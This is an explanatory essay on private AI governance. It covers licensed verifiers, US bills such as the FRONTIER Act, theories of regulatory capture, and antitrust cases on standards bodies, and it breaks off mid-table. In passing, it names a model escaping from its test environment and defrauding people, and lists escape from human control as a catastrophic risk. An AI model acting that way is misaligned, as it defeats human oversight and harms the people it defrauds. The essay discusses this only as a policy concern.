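# Corruption, Capture and Over-regulation in Private AI Governance

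## What private AI governance is and how it can fail

In private AI governance, private organisations called verifiers, rather than a government agency, check whether companies build artificial intelligence safely. In the versions that have reached American legislatures, the government decides what counts as safe enough, licenses the verifiers through a licensing body, and can revoke their licences. US bills call a verifier an independent verification organization (IVO). Verifiers inspect developers, the few firms that train "frontier" models, which are the most capable AI systems of their time.

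Private firms have done similar work in other fields for decades. They rate bonds, audit company accounts, test cars and accredit hospitals, and some have failed badly. Whether AI verifiers would fail too depends partly on how the law sets them up.

### Why not an agency, and why not the companies themselves

The best-known statement of the idea is *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. They start from what they call a technical deficit. Legislators and officials govern through statutes, rules and court judgments, and they struggle to turn these into working controls on systems whose behaviour even the designers cannot fully predict. The technology also changes faster than officials can write rules. Governments have mostly responded by relying on technical standards bodies outside government,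 which creates a democratic deficit. How much risk to health or political stability a society should accept in return for more efficient software is a question of values, and the engineers on industry committees are not accountable to voters.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) makes more practical complaints about government agencies. Ball doubts that anyone can govern AI without using it heavily, and agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress also underfunds agencies even when both parties like their work. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems and too little funding. Developers also need to share sensitive information about risks, but they fear antitrust cases if they share it with one another and fear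 that an aggressive regulator might use it against them. Ball thinks a neutral private body could win their trust and points to the Frontier Model Forum, which already passes such information between developers. But developers founded the Forum, so its neutrality is doubtful.

The weakest argument against government agencies is the one people often put first, that they lack expertise. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes, both government bodies, have by most accounts hired able people despite official pay scales and slow recruitment, so he doesn't count hiring among the problems peculiar to government. The remaining arguments are about speed, money and trust. The one about money also applies to private governance, because a Congress that underfunds an export-control office can also underfund the office that licenses verifiers.

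Few people now defend leaving developers to check themselves. Anthropic conceded in a June 2026 policy framework that "self-assessment is not enough", as quoted in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a survey of industry positions by Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers. But companies agree less than that title suggests. By Fathom's account, OpenAI wants each developer to hire its own auditor, with no government-licensed corps of evaluators, and would let the government advise on a dangerous model but not block it.

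### The regulatory market

Hadfield and Clark's remedy is a regulatory market, in which government sets the outcome it wants and private regulators choose how to achieve it. The outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank's systems approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. To get a licence, a private regulator must show that its methods achieve the outcome, and government audits it afterwards. Every company in the field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch.

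A licensed regulator could write rules and send inspectors, but Hadfield and Clark hope it would also invent new ways to regulate. A bank regulator, for instance, might build machine-learning tools and require its clients to let those tools sample their transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to drive investment in such inventions, which they think the public sector is unlikely to produce. They also expect private regulators to work across borders, licensed by many governments at once, whereas diplomats have struggled to agree on anything beyond abstract principles. They first published the proposal in December 2019 and do not claim that it suits every case.

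This design depends on the government measuring outcomes. Companies will compare regulators on cost and convenience, and a regulator can improve on both by asking fewer questions, unless the government notices the results getting worse and stops it. That seems feasible for bank fraud, which happens every day and can be counted. But a careless verifier of AI models could go for years without a disaster, and so could a careful one, so the licensing body would have little in their records to tell them apart.

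### Ball's voluntary version

Ball adopts the market model but makes participation optional. A legislature would set up a commission to license private verifiers that have technical and legal credibility and can show they are independent of industry. A federal commission would include the heads of agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with members appointed by Congress and the president. The commission could approve, investigate and dismiss verifiers, but it would have no broad power to make rules, because Ball wants to prevent political interference and keep the commission from gradually expanding its role.

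A developer may then opt in by choosing a verifier, which publishes technical standards for safety and security, certifies the developer against them and audits it once a year. In return for meeting the standards, the developer gets a safe harbour, which protects it from some lawsuits. The protection covers tort claims (civil suits over injury or lost property) where someone else misused the developer's model. For example, if a swindler used a certified developer's model to cheat thousands of people, the victims could not sue the developer in tort. People could still sue if the model itself escaped from its test environment and began defrauding them, and consumer protection and civil rights statutes would still apply.

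A developer would lose the safe harbour if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and a verifier could withdraw it from a client that broke the standards. Ball would also accept a weaker version, such as one covering only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

Finally, the commission audits the verifiers periodically, decides whether to renew their licences, and can revoke the licence of a negligent one, such as a verifier that ignored a client's violations. All of that verifier's clients then lose their protection. This is Ball's main answer to verifier shopping, the practice of choosing whichever verifier looks most lenient.

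Because participation is voluntary, a developer unhappy with a demanding verifier can switch to a more lenient one or go without. Ball sees the option to go without as a virtue because it provides a market test of the whole scheme against ordinary liability law. That option limits how burdensome verifiers can become, but it also gives every verifier a reason to go easy on the large developers whose business it most depends on.

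Both proposals come from interested parties. Clark's company is among those that verifiers would inspect, as Ball points out, and Ball held a fellowship at Fathom when the 2025 paper appeared. These ties are not an argument against either scheme, but they are relevant because both schemes are supposed to be independent.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The idea of licensing private verifiers has led to a failed California bill, a study, a pilot and a federal bill, but none of these yet requires a developer to hire a licensed verifier. The California bill, SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state license the verifiers.

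Virginia's original bill was similarly ambitious. It would have had the state's information technology agency license verifiers with help from a new advisory board (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). The legislature voted for a study instead, by 84–14 and 40–0 according to Fathom (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to study the size of the risks, whether usable measures of them exist, existing standards, ways of testing whether safeguards work, the practice of other states, and the cost. The commission must consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it only if it favours a framework. The listed topics do not include who would pay the verifiers or how they would stay independent.

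Connecticut went further in May 2026. Its SB 5, a broad law that also covers chatbots and the use of AI in employment, passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17, according to Settra's *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (2026). The law lets the state run a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers. Connecticut sets the safety outcomes, the verifiers test whether products meet them, and participating companies earn what Fathom calls "a trusted market signal". The law takes effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*, so it is too early to look for results.

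The most ambitious measure is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which remains a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to the broader Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had put out for discussion in June. Duties under the bill accumulate with a developer's size:

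| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
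| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the verifier must make the harder judgment of whether the framework and the developer's conduct under it are good enough. Under the bill's test, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from human control.

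The largest developers would have to give the verifier access to their staff, systems and unredacted records, and the assessment would extend to models they use only inside the company. The verifier would report to the developer and the licensing body simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of the report, the developer would have to file a response with the government and publish a summary and a redacted copy. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

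Unlike Ball's bargain, this would require the largest developers to join and give them no safe harbour from tort claims. It would instead protect the verifier, which victims of a catastrophe could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers and write the rules on their conflicts of interest. States could no longer impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risk. A voluntary pilot like Connecticut's would probably survive because it places no obligation on anyone.

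Fathom now wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injury and property damage, and it acknowledges that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. Hadfield and Clark had wanted a market in which buyers were required to take part and sellers competed for their business.

### Where each failure can enter

In all these schemes, authority runs down the same chain:

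legislature → licensing body → verifier → developer

Corruption is the abuse of an overseer's position for private gain, such as when a verifier sells a favourable finding or one of its employees leaks a developer's secrets. Regulatory capture is the steady shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry or some of its firms. Capture can happen without bribery, and Ball describes it as arising "almost sociologically" from routine contact between regulators and firms that know far more than the regulators do. Over-regulation is oversight whose burdens outweigh the harm it prevents, either because the overseer is too cautious or the rules have grown needlessly complicated.

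Incompetence is easy to mistake for corruption, capture or over-regulation. Assessors can be honest, independent and sensible and still get the answer wrong, because reliable evaluations of AI systems remain very hard to build, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes clear. Suppose a verifier passes a model that later helps someone mount a cyberattack. The test may have been poor, the verifier may have come to see risk as the developer does, or it may have taken money for the result. One case will not show which explanation is right, but a run of cases might. Poor tests tend to produce mistakes in both directions, whereas a captured verifier's mistakes favour its clients and an over-cautious verifier's mistakes delay safe models. Better tests fix incompetence but do little about a verifier that does not want to find problems.

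The legislature sets the goal that everyone below it must pursue and approves the funding. Capture can start there if developers help draft a target they already meet, and over-regulation can start there too. Ball worries more about the occupations that AI threatens than about developers, who in recent decades have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. Lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies could all press a single powerful regulator for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its output. To guard against this, Ball proposes having several verifiers and limiting them to physical injury and loss of property. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on a standard that weighs benefits against risks.

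An official at the licensing body could sell a licence or grant one as a political favour. It seems more likely that an understaffed office will have to judge methods that only the applicants understand, and will take their word for it. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence when doing so would punish all of its clients, including those that did nothing wrong.

The verifier is the most exposed party. It sees trade secrets that it could leak. It will probably recruit from the industry, and Ball acknowledges that some recruits may have a financial stake in the developers they assess. If developers choose and pay the verifier, it has a commercial reason to be lenient. It can also have a reason to ask for too much. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence when a model it verified proves inadequately safe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended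 sufficient corrective action. None of the bill's listed grounds for revocation concerns asking for too much, so a prudent verifier would err towards recommending more.

The developer holds the information a verifier needs. It can slow the verifier down with security procedures, which the bill permits if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored, though the verifier must report any material limit on its access. A verifier that needs the developer's staff to explain every system is already partly captured, though a developer that merely conceals a danger has not captured the verifier.

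Ball's list of dangers is slightly different. Ball ends the 2025 paper by saying that the scheme has safeguards against corruption and over-regulation, but could still fall to "corruption, undue risk aversion, torpor, and the proliferation of needless complexity". Undue risk aversion and needless complexity both lead to over-regulation. Torpor can let dangerous models pass if a verifier's tests go out of date, or delay harmless ones if the verifier is slow with its paperwork. The list omits capture, which Ball discusses at length as a weakness of government regulators. For private verifiers, Ball discusses only the narrower problem of staff with ties to industry. But the sociological account doesn't require the overseer to be a public official.

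Ball adds at the end of the proposal that whether a scheme avoids these dangers often depends on culture, which "clever technocratic tweaks" cannot fix. Ball gives no evidence for this, and it fits poorly with a proposal that relies on incentives, namely the prospect of a safe harbour, the threat of losing a licence and competition between verifiers for clients. If habit and character determine whether overseers stay honest, these incentives matter less than the proposal needs them to.

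## How regulators come to serve the industry they regulate

Scholars have offered several explanations of regulatory capture since the early 1970s. Each suggests a different way that AI developers could bias a verifier in their favour, or that one developer could bias it against another.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the rules then work mainly to its benefit. Earlier economists had mostly assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public, for instance from monopolies. Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but it has become the standard reference for the idea.

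One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 for each American. Hardly anyone would study oil policy or campaign against the quota to save $25. The industry gained less than the public lost, since Stigler reckoned it would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. But so few companies shared the gain that each had good reason to lobby. A politician who turned down ten such industries would face strong opposition from all of them and gain few votes in return.

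Stigler argued that the oil industry didn't simply ask for cash because new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share of it. An industry therefore prefers rules that keep newcomers out, and Stigler hypothesized that any industry or occupation with enough political power will seek them. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

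Stigler tested the theory on truck regulation. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railways, which were losing short-distance freight to them, had an interest in low limits. If the railways had influence, limits should have been strictest where rail journeys were short, and they were. Each extra hundred miles in a state's average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. Limits were also higher where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better, though for six-wheel trucks the effect of roads was not statistically significant. More direct evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

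Stigler also tested when states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations. The results were much weaker, and more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it.

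Stigler's account also tends to leave one winner. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, generalised it in 1976 by letting several groups compete for a politician's favour. In his model, political support rises with the industry's profits and falls with the price that consumers pay. The politician raises the price until one more cent would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain from producers. As long as both groups have some influence, the price settles between the competitive level and the monopoly level, so the industry gets part of what it wants. The balance shifts when a new group organises. In AI, the groups would include developers, the businesses that buy their models, safety campaigners, and the professions that Ball expects to lobby for slower progress.

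### A regulator who gains by keeping quiet

Neither Stigler nor Peltzman explains how an agency can favour an industry without the politicians who oversee it noticing. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published as a journal article in 1991) focuses on the agency's private knowledge.

The model has three parties, which are a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress does not. A firm with cheap technology can therefore claim that it is expensive and keep the difference in cost, which economists call an information rent. Congress relies on the agency to investigate. With some probability the agency discovers the truth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and claim it found nothing, and the firm will reward it for doing so.

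Suppose the truth would cost the firm $100 million. Rewarding officials is inefficient, because bribes are illegal and dinners or job offers are worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver. If the firm must spend $4 to give officials $1 worth of benefit, it can offer them at most $25 million worth for their silence. Congress can match that by paying the agency $25 million whenever it produces damaging evidence. In general:

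reward for damaging evidence ≥ firm's rent ÷ cost to the firm of delivering $1 of benefit

These rewards are expensive, so Congress will also try to shrink the rent. It can do this by reimbursing more of the firm's costs, which leaves the firm less to hide but also less reason to economise. The risk of capture therefore costs money even when no official gives in. Laffont and Tirole suggest that actual collusion is probably only a small part of capture's effect, and that the larger part is the rules that exist to prevent it.

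They also conclude, contrary to the comforting side of Peltzman's theory, that pressure from opposing groups can add up instead of cancelling out, and that a group's power depends on what it wants as well as on how much it is willing to pay. A group that benefits when Congress stays ignorant has more power than one that benefits when Congress learns the truth, because the agency can suppress evidence but cannot invent it.

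A verifier would be in much the same position as this agency. It could find a dangerous ability in a model and report that it had found nothing, and the licensing body would struggle to tell that report from an honest one. The analogy suggests paying verifiers for the problems they find, or relying less on any single report. It is imperfect, though, because the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model either has conclusive evidence or has none, whereas the results of an AI evaluation are often open to interpretation. A verifier could slant its conclusions without hiding anything, and one paid for every problem it found would soon report too many.

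A company can reward a lenient regulator with a lucrative future job instead of cash. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) show in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a company may prefer to do this because everyone can see whom it hires. Regulators still in office see each appointment and can expect a similar reward if they are lenient.

### Capture without a bargain

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to share the views of the people in it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and applies the idea to bank regulation in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). He argues that banks won over federal regulators before the 2008 crash partly by persuading them that deregulation was good for the public.

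Kwak identifies three routes to capture, all of which would be hard to outlaw. Regulators are more willing to accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people they know socially. ProMarket quotes Kwak as adding that this can happen while regulators also pursue their material interests in the ordinary way. A supervisor might hope for a job at a bank and also sincerely believe what its executives say about risk.

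Relying on industry information can have the same effect with even less contact. Gathering independent data costs money, and a firm will supply its own data free, so an agency with a small budget may pass on the firm's data. The firm then decides what the government knows, even though nobody has exchanged a favour. AI verifiers would face this temptation constantly, because only the developer can explain how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it discarded.

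Cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part of writing the chapter was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who has always believed in free markets may favour deregulation without ever having met a banker. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded that proof is difficult, because regulatory decisions have too many causes and data on such things as where regulators' children go to school are hard to find.

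### What it takes to prove capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's chapter, think people are far too quick to call regulation captured. A rule that pleases an industry may also be good policy, and a bad rule may be an honest mistake. They therefore count regulation as captured only if the industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned it away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

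One test for capture requires an accuser to do three things. The accuser must first set out what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must provide evidence that the industry sought the change and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

Lobbying alone is weak evidence of capture, since companies lobby for sensible rules too. Suppose developers lobbied the licensing body to double the amount of computing power at which they must hire a verifier, and it did. Officials might have raised the threshold because smaller models had turned out to pose little danger. Critics who called this capture would need to explain why the old threshold was better, and then find some sign, in drafts, minutes or the timing of meetings, that lobbying had changed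 the officials' minds.

This test is demanding, and it fits cultural capture badly. If officials absorb an industry's outlook over years of ordinary contact, there may be no intention to find. Applied strictly, Carpenter and Moss's test would not count many of the regulators Kwak worries about as captured. That seems acceptable for a test meant to prevent loose accusations, but it means that failing to prove capture is weak evidence of its absence.

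Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely different regulator. Under weak capture, the industry has weakened the rules, but they still do more good than harm. Weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a regulator, although people often use the word capture to argue for abolishing one. Wallach, reviewing the book, describes how political debate turns careful scholarship of this kind into "rhetorical weaponry".

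### Rules that raise rivals' costs

Capture can make rules too weak or too strict. Carpenter calls capture that weakens rules "corrosive capture", and most people who worry about powerful companies have this kind in mind. Stigler's railways instead wanted a strict rule that applied to someone else. A company may even welcome a rule that also applies to it, if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983.

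Fixed costs make it possible for regulators to serve the industry they regulate. For example, two AI developers might each make $30 on every yearly subscription they sell. Suppose a new rule requires both to spend $20 million a year on assessments, documents and compliance staff, however many customers they have.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 50 million | 500,000 |
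| Profit before the rule | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Cost of the rule | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost per subscription | $0.40 | $40 |
| Profit after the rule | $1.48 billion | Loss of $5 million |

The small developer now needs about 667,000 subscribers to break even, and it will close if it cannot find them. If its customers then move to the large developer, they bring in $15 million of profit, so the rule costs the large developer only $5 million overall. If two small rivals of this size close, the large developer comes out $10 million ahead, and it gains more if it then raises its prices.

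The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes AI regulation is especially prone to capture by industry. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists did so out of conviction, and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. In its version, AI safety campaigners are the Baptists and established developers are the bootleggers. Competition gives those developers a motive to support regulation, since by the institute's figures the quality-adjusted price of generative AI models has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

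The theory is plausible, but R Street offers no case in which a developer obtained a rule this way. The arithmetic also does not show that a rule is wrong, because the figures would be the same for a rule that prevented a disaster. Some small companies ought to close if they cannot afford to operate safely. Anyone who alleges capture still has to say what the public interest requires.

The FRONTIER Act would mostly avoid the problem in the table, because only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue would have to retain a verifier. This fits Stigler's observation that small firms often do better in politics than in markets. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 percent of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8 percent. But a large developer could still gain from what a verifier's standards require. It might press for a testing method it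 already uses, or for a safeguard that works only on a company's own servers, which would rule out competitors that publish their models for anyone to download.

### Two standards bodies before the Supreme Court

Companies have used private standards against their rivals in a similar way, and two of the resulting lawsuits reached the US Supreme Court. Both involved reputable associations that set standards on mundane subjects.

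The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a safety code for boilers that nearly every state had written into law. The code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Then a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

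John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply, and a staff member sent it on ASME's letterhead. The reply implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller told its employees to warn customers that the rival product failed the code. Hydrolevel later obtained a partial correction, but its business never recovered.

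Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws, which forbid companies to conspire against competitors. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that ASME itself was liable, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. James and Hardin had acted with ASME's apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably take their words for ASME's. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to stop its volunteers from abusing its name, and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

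The second case required more people. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code, which state and local governments routinely adopt. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit (the tubing that protects electrical wires), proposed that the code permit plastic conduit as well as steel. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a majority vote of the members at the annual meeting.

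Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies packed the meeting with 230 new members they had recruited. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, staff from divisions that made no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. On appeal, the association's board decided that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them.

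Allied Tube argued that because governments adopt the code, it had really been lobbying them, and that the antitrust laws do not cover lobbying. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. No government had given the association official authority, and some of the people voting stood to profit by excluding a competitor. A company that helps decide a private standard under those conditions is responsible for the effects the standard itself has on the market.

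Both cases show how little a company may need to capture a private standard. McDonnell & Miller needed two men in the right posts, and the steel companies needed a few hundred memberships. Yet the rulings would only partly protect the public from captured AI verifiers. Hydrolevel and Indian Head had lost sales, which gave them a reason to sue and damages to claim. When a captured standard is too lenient, every company in the industry may be content with it and have no reason to sue. A court might also treat a licensed verifier differently from the fire association, because the verifier would hold authority from a government.

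### Industry influence on AI policy and AI standards

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few detailed studies of capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, excluding anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of channels through which industry might influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

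| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing the problem, the measures of harm or the default remedy | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to technical or social prestige | 7 |
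| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of rule-makers | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those were skeptical. One said that developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That is no longer true of companies large enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The other said that barriers to entry meant little in a business where one training run could cost a billion dollars. This argument holds up better, since the $20 million rule in the example above would add only 2 percent to that cost.

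The counts show what a small, non-random group considered important after seeing a list, so they don't measure how strong or successful each channel was. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it had. At the time, nobody in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little to capture.

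Some of the experts' worries still seem justified. They were concerned that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for later law. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an auditor to check whether they follow safety frameworks they write themselves. This is the sort of default that worried the experts, though it may be a sensible place to start and does not prove that anyone captured Congress.

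*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further, concluding that the public should treat capture as an emergency. It lists 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. But the study did not try to measure how far capture actually occurs, and its categories include violations of privacy and copyright law, which Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture unless the violations changed the regulation. One of the study's examples comes closer to meeting that test. Birhane and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped draft, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Calling this capture would still require evidence that the companies' efforts caused the change.

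Technical standards are easier for industry to influence because fewer people watch them. The European Union relies on a private standards committee to turn its AI Act into detailed requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of that committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Having members on a committee does not mean controlling it, and companies do know the most about their own systems. But those who can afford to attend can control a committee in practice, even if it is open to everyone.

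Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, want AI governance to rest mainly on voluntary standards, but they acknowledge that large companies employ specialists to follow every proposal and submit many of their own, which civil society groups rarely have the time or money to do. AI's complexity makes this imbalance worse, because the other participants may not notice that an apparently technical choice favours one company. Mueller and Yoo suggest supporting weaker groups, handling conflicts of interest better, and requiring agreement within each group of participants instead of among all participants together. The last of these would have made Allied Tube's plan much harder, since 230 recruits from the steel industry could have swayed only one group.

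### Whether private verifiers are easier to capture than agencies

Government agencies are not especially independent of industry themselves. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. They also point out that chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and application developers want different things, and each can resist the others. R Street adds that competition keeps private overseers in check, because one that fails to give credible assurances of safety will lose its reputation and then its customers. It offers credit-rating agencies as an example, but they are a poor one because they overrated many mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

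Mueller and Yoo accept that industry influence may be stronger in private bodies, where companies help make the decisions instead of lobbying the people who do. American agencies must usually publish draft rules, answer comments and defend the result in court. A private verifier would have these duties only if the law imposed them. Its staff would also work in a small field. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed noted that AI auditors already attend and speak at the same events as the industry, and suspected "a bit of indirect influence".

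A developer that wants lighter oversight, and can choose its verifier, needs to find only one lenient verifier. Burdening a rival is harder, because the developer must win over every verifier the rival might choose. With a single government agency, winning over that agency is enough for either purpose. Competing verifiers should therefore be better than an agency at resisting capture aimed at newcomers, but worse at resisting pressure for leniency. That seems like a bad tradeoff for catastrophic risks, unless the licensing body can identify and remove lenient verifiers.

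Verifiers also lose their advantage over an agency if they all apply the same standard. A common standard would make assessments easier to compare and stop verifiers from competing to write the weakest one. But whoever controlled the committee that wrote it could disadvantage a rival everywhere at once, as the steel companies did.

### Capturing the licensing body

Laffont and Tirole's remedy works only if Congress wants to serve the public. They admit that this assumption is too simple, since interest groups influence Congress too. In a scheme with verifiers, the licensing body plays the role that Congress plays in their model, and developers could lobby over its appointments, budget and licence conditions.

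Verifiers would also have reasons to lobby the regulator. Once licensed, they would be a small industry with a valuable privilege, the kind of group that Stigler expected to seek control over entry. They could argue for more demanding qualifications, longer experience or a limit on the number of licences, and each proposal would sound like a concern for quality. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers is reasonable for a pilot. If it became permanent, those five would have a reason to defend it, and it would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped would produce better ways to regulate.

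Developers might not object, since they would know the existing verifiers and their methods and might prefer them to a newcomer with harder tests. The two industries could then push the licensing body in the same direction, opposed only by a scattered public.

Ball's commission would have no broad power to make rules, which limits what anyone could gain by capturing it. Laffont and Tirole's model supports that approach, since firms have less reason to pay for influence over a regulator when less is at stake. But the commission would still decide which verifiers keep their licences, so developers who captured it could get it to renew a lax verifier's licence.

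## When the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector

A verifier can have a reason to go easy on developers even if nobody has captured the licensing body, because a developer that chooses and pays its verifier can also switch to another. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), by the legal think tank the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), raises this objection to the FRONTIER Act, California's failed SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot. Under all three, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

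Developers would also have reasons unrelated to safety to want a favourable finding. SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from tort suits, and according to LawAI, a Connecticut certificate would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would need a verifier to avoid daily penalties. A developer may therefore want the verifier's approval and care little whether it is accurate.

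### When leniency pays

Suppose a verifier finds a weakness that would delay a developer's next model by three months. It can report the weakness in full and risk losing the client, or play it down and risk losing its licence. As a matter of money alone, it gains from leniency when:

q × V > p × L

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | How much likelier the client is to leave if the verifier is strict | 40 percentage points |
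| V | Profit the verifier expects from the client if it stays | $30 million |
| p | Chance that the licensing body discovers the leniency and punishes it | 10 percent |
| L | What the verifier then loses | $60 million |

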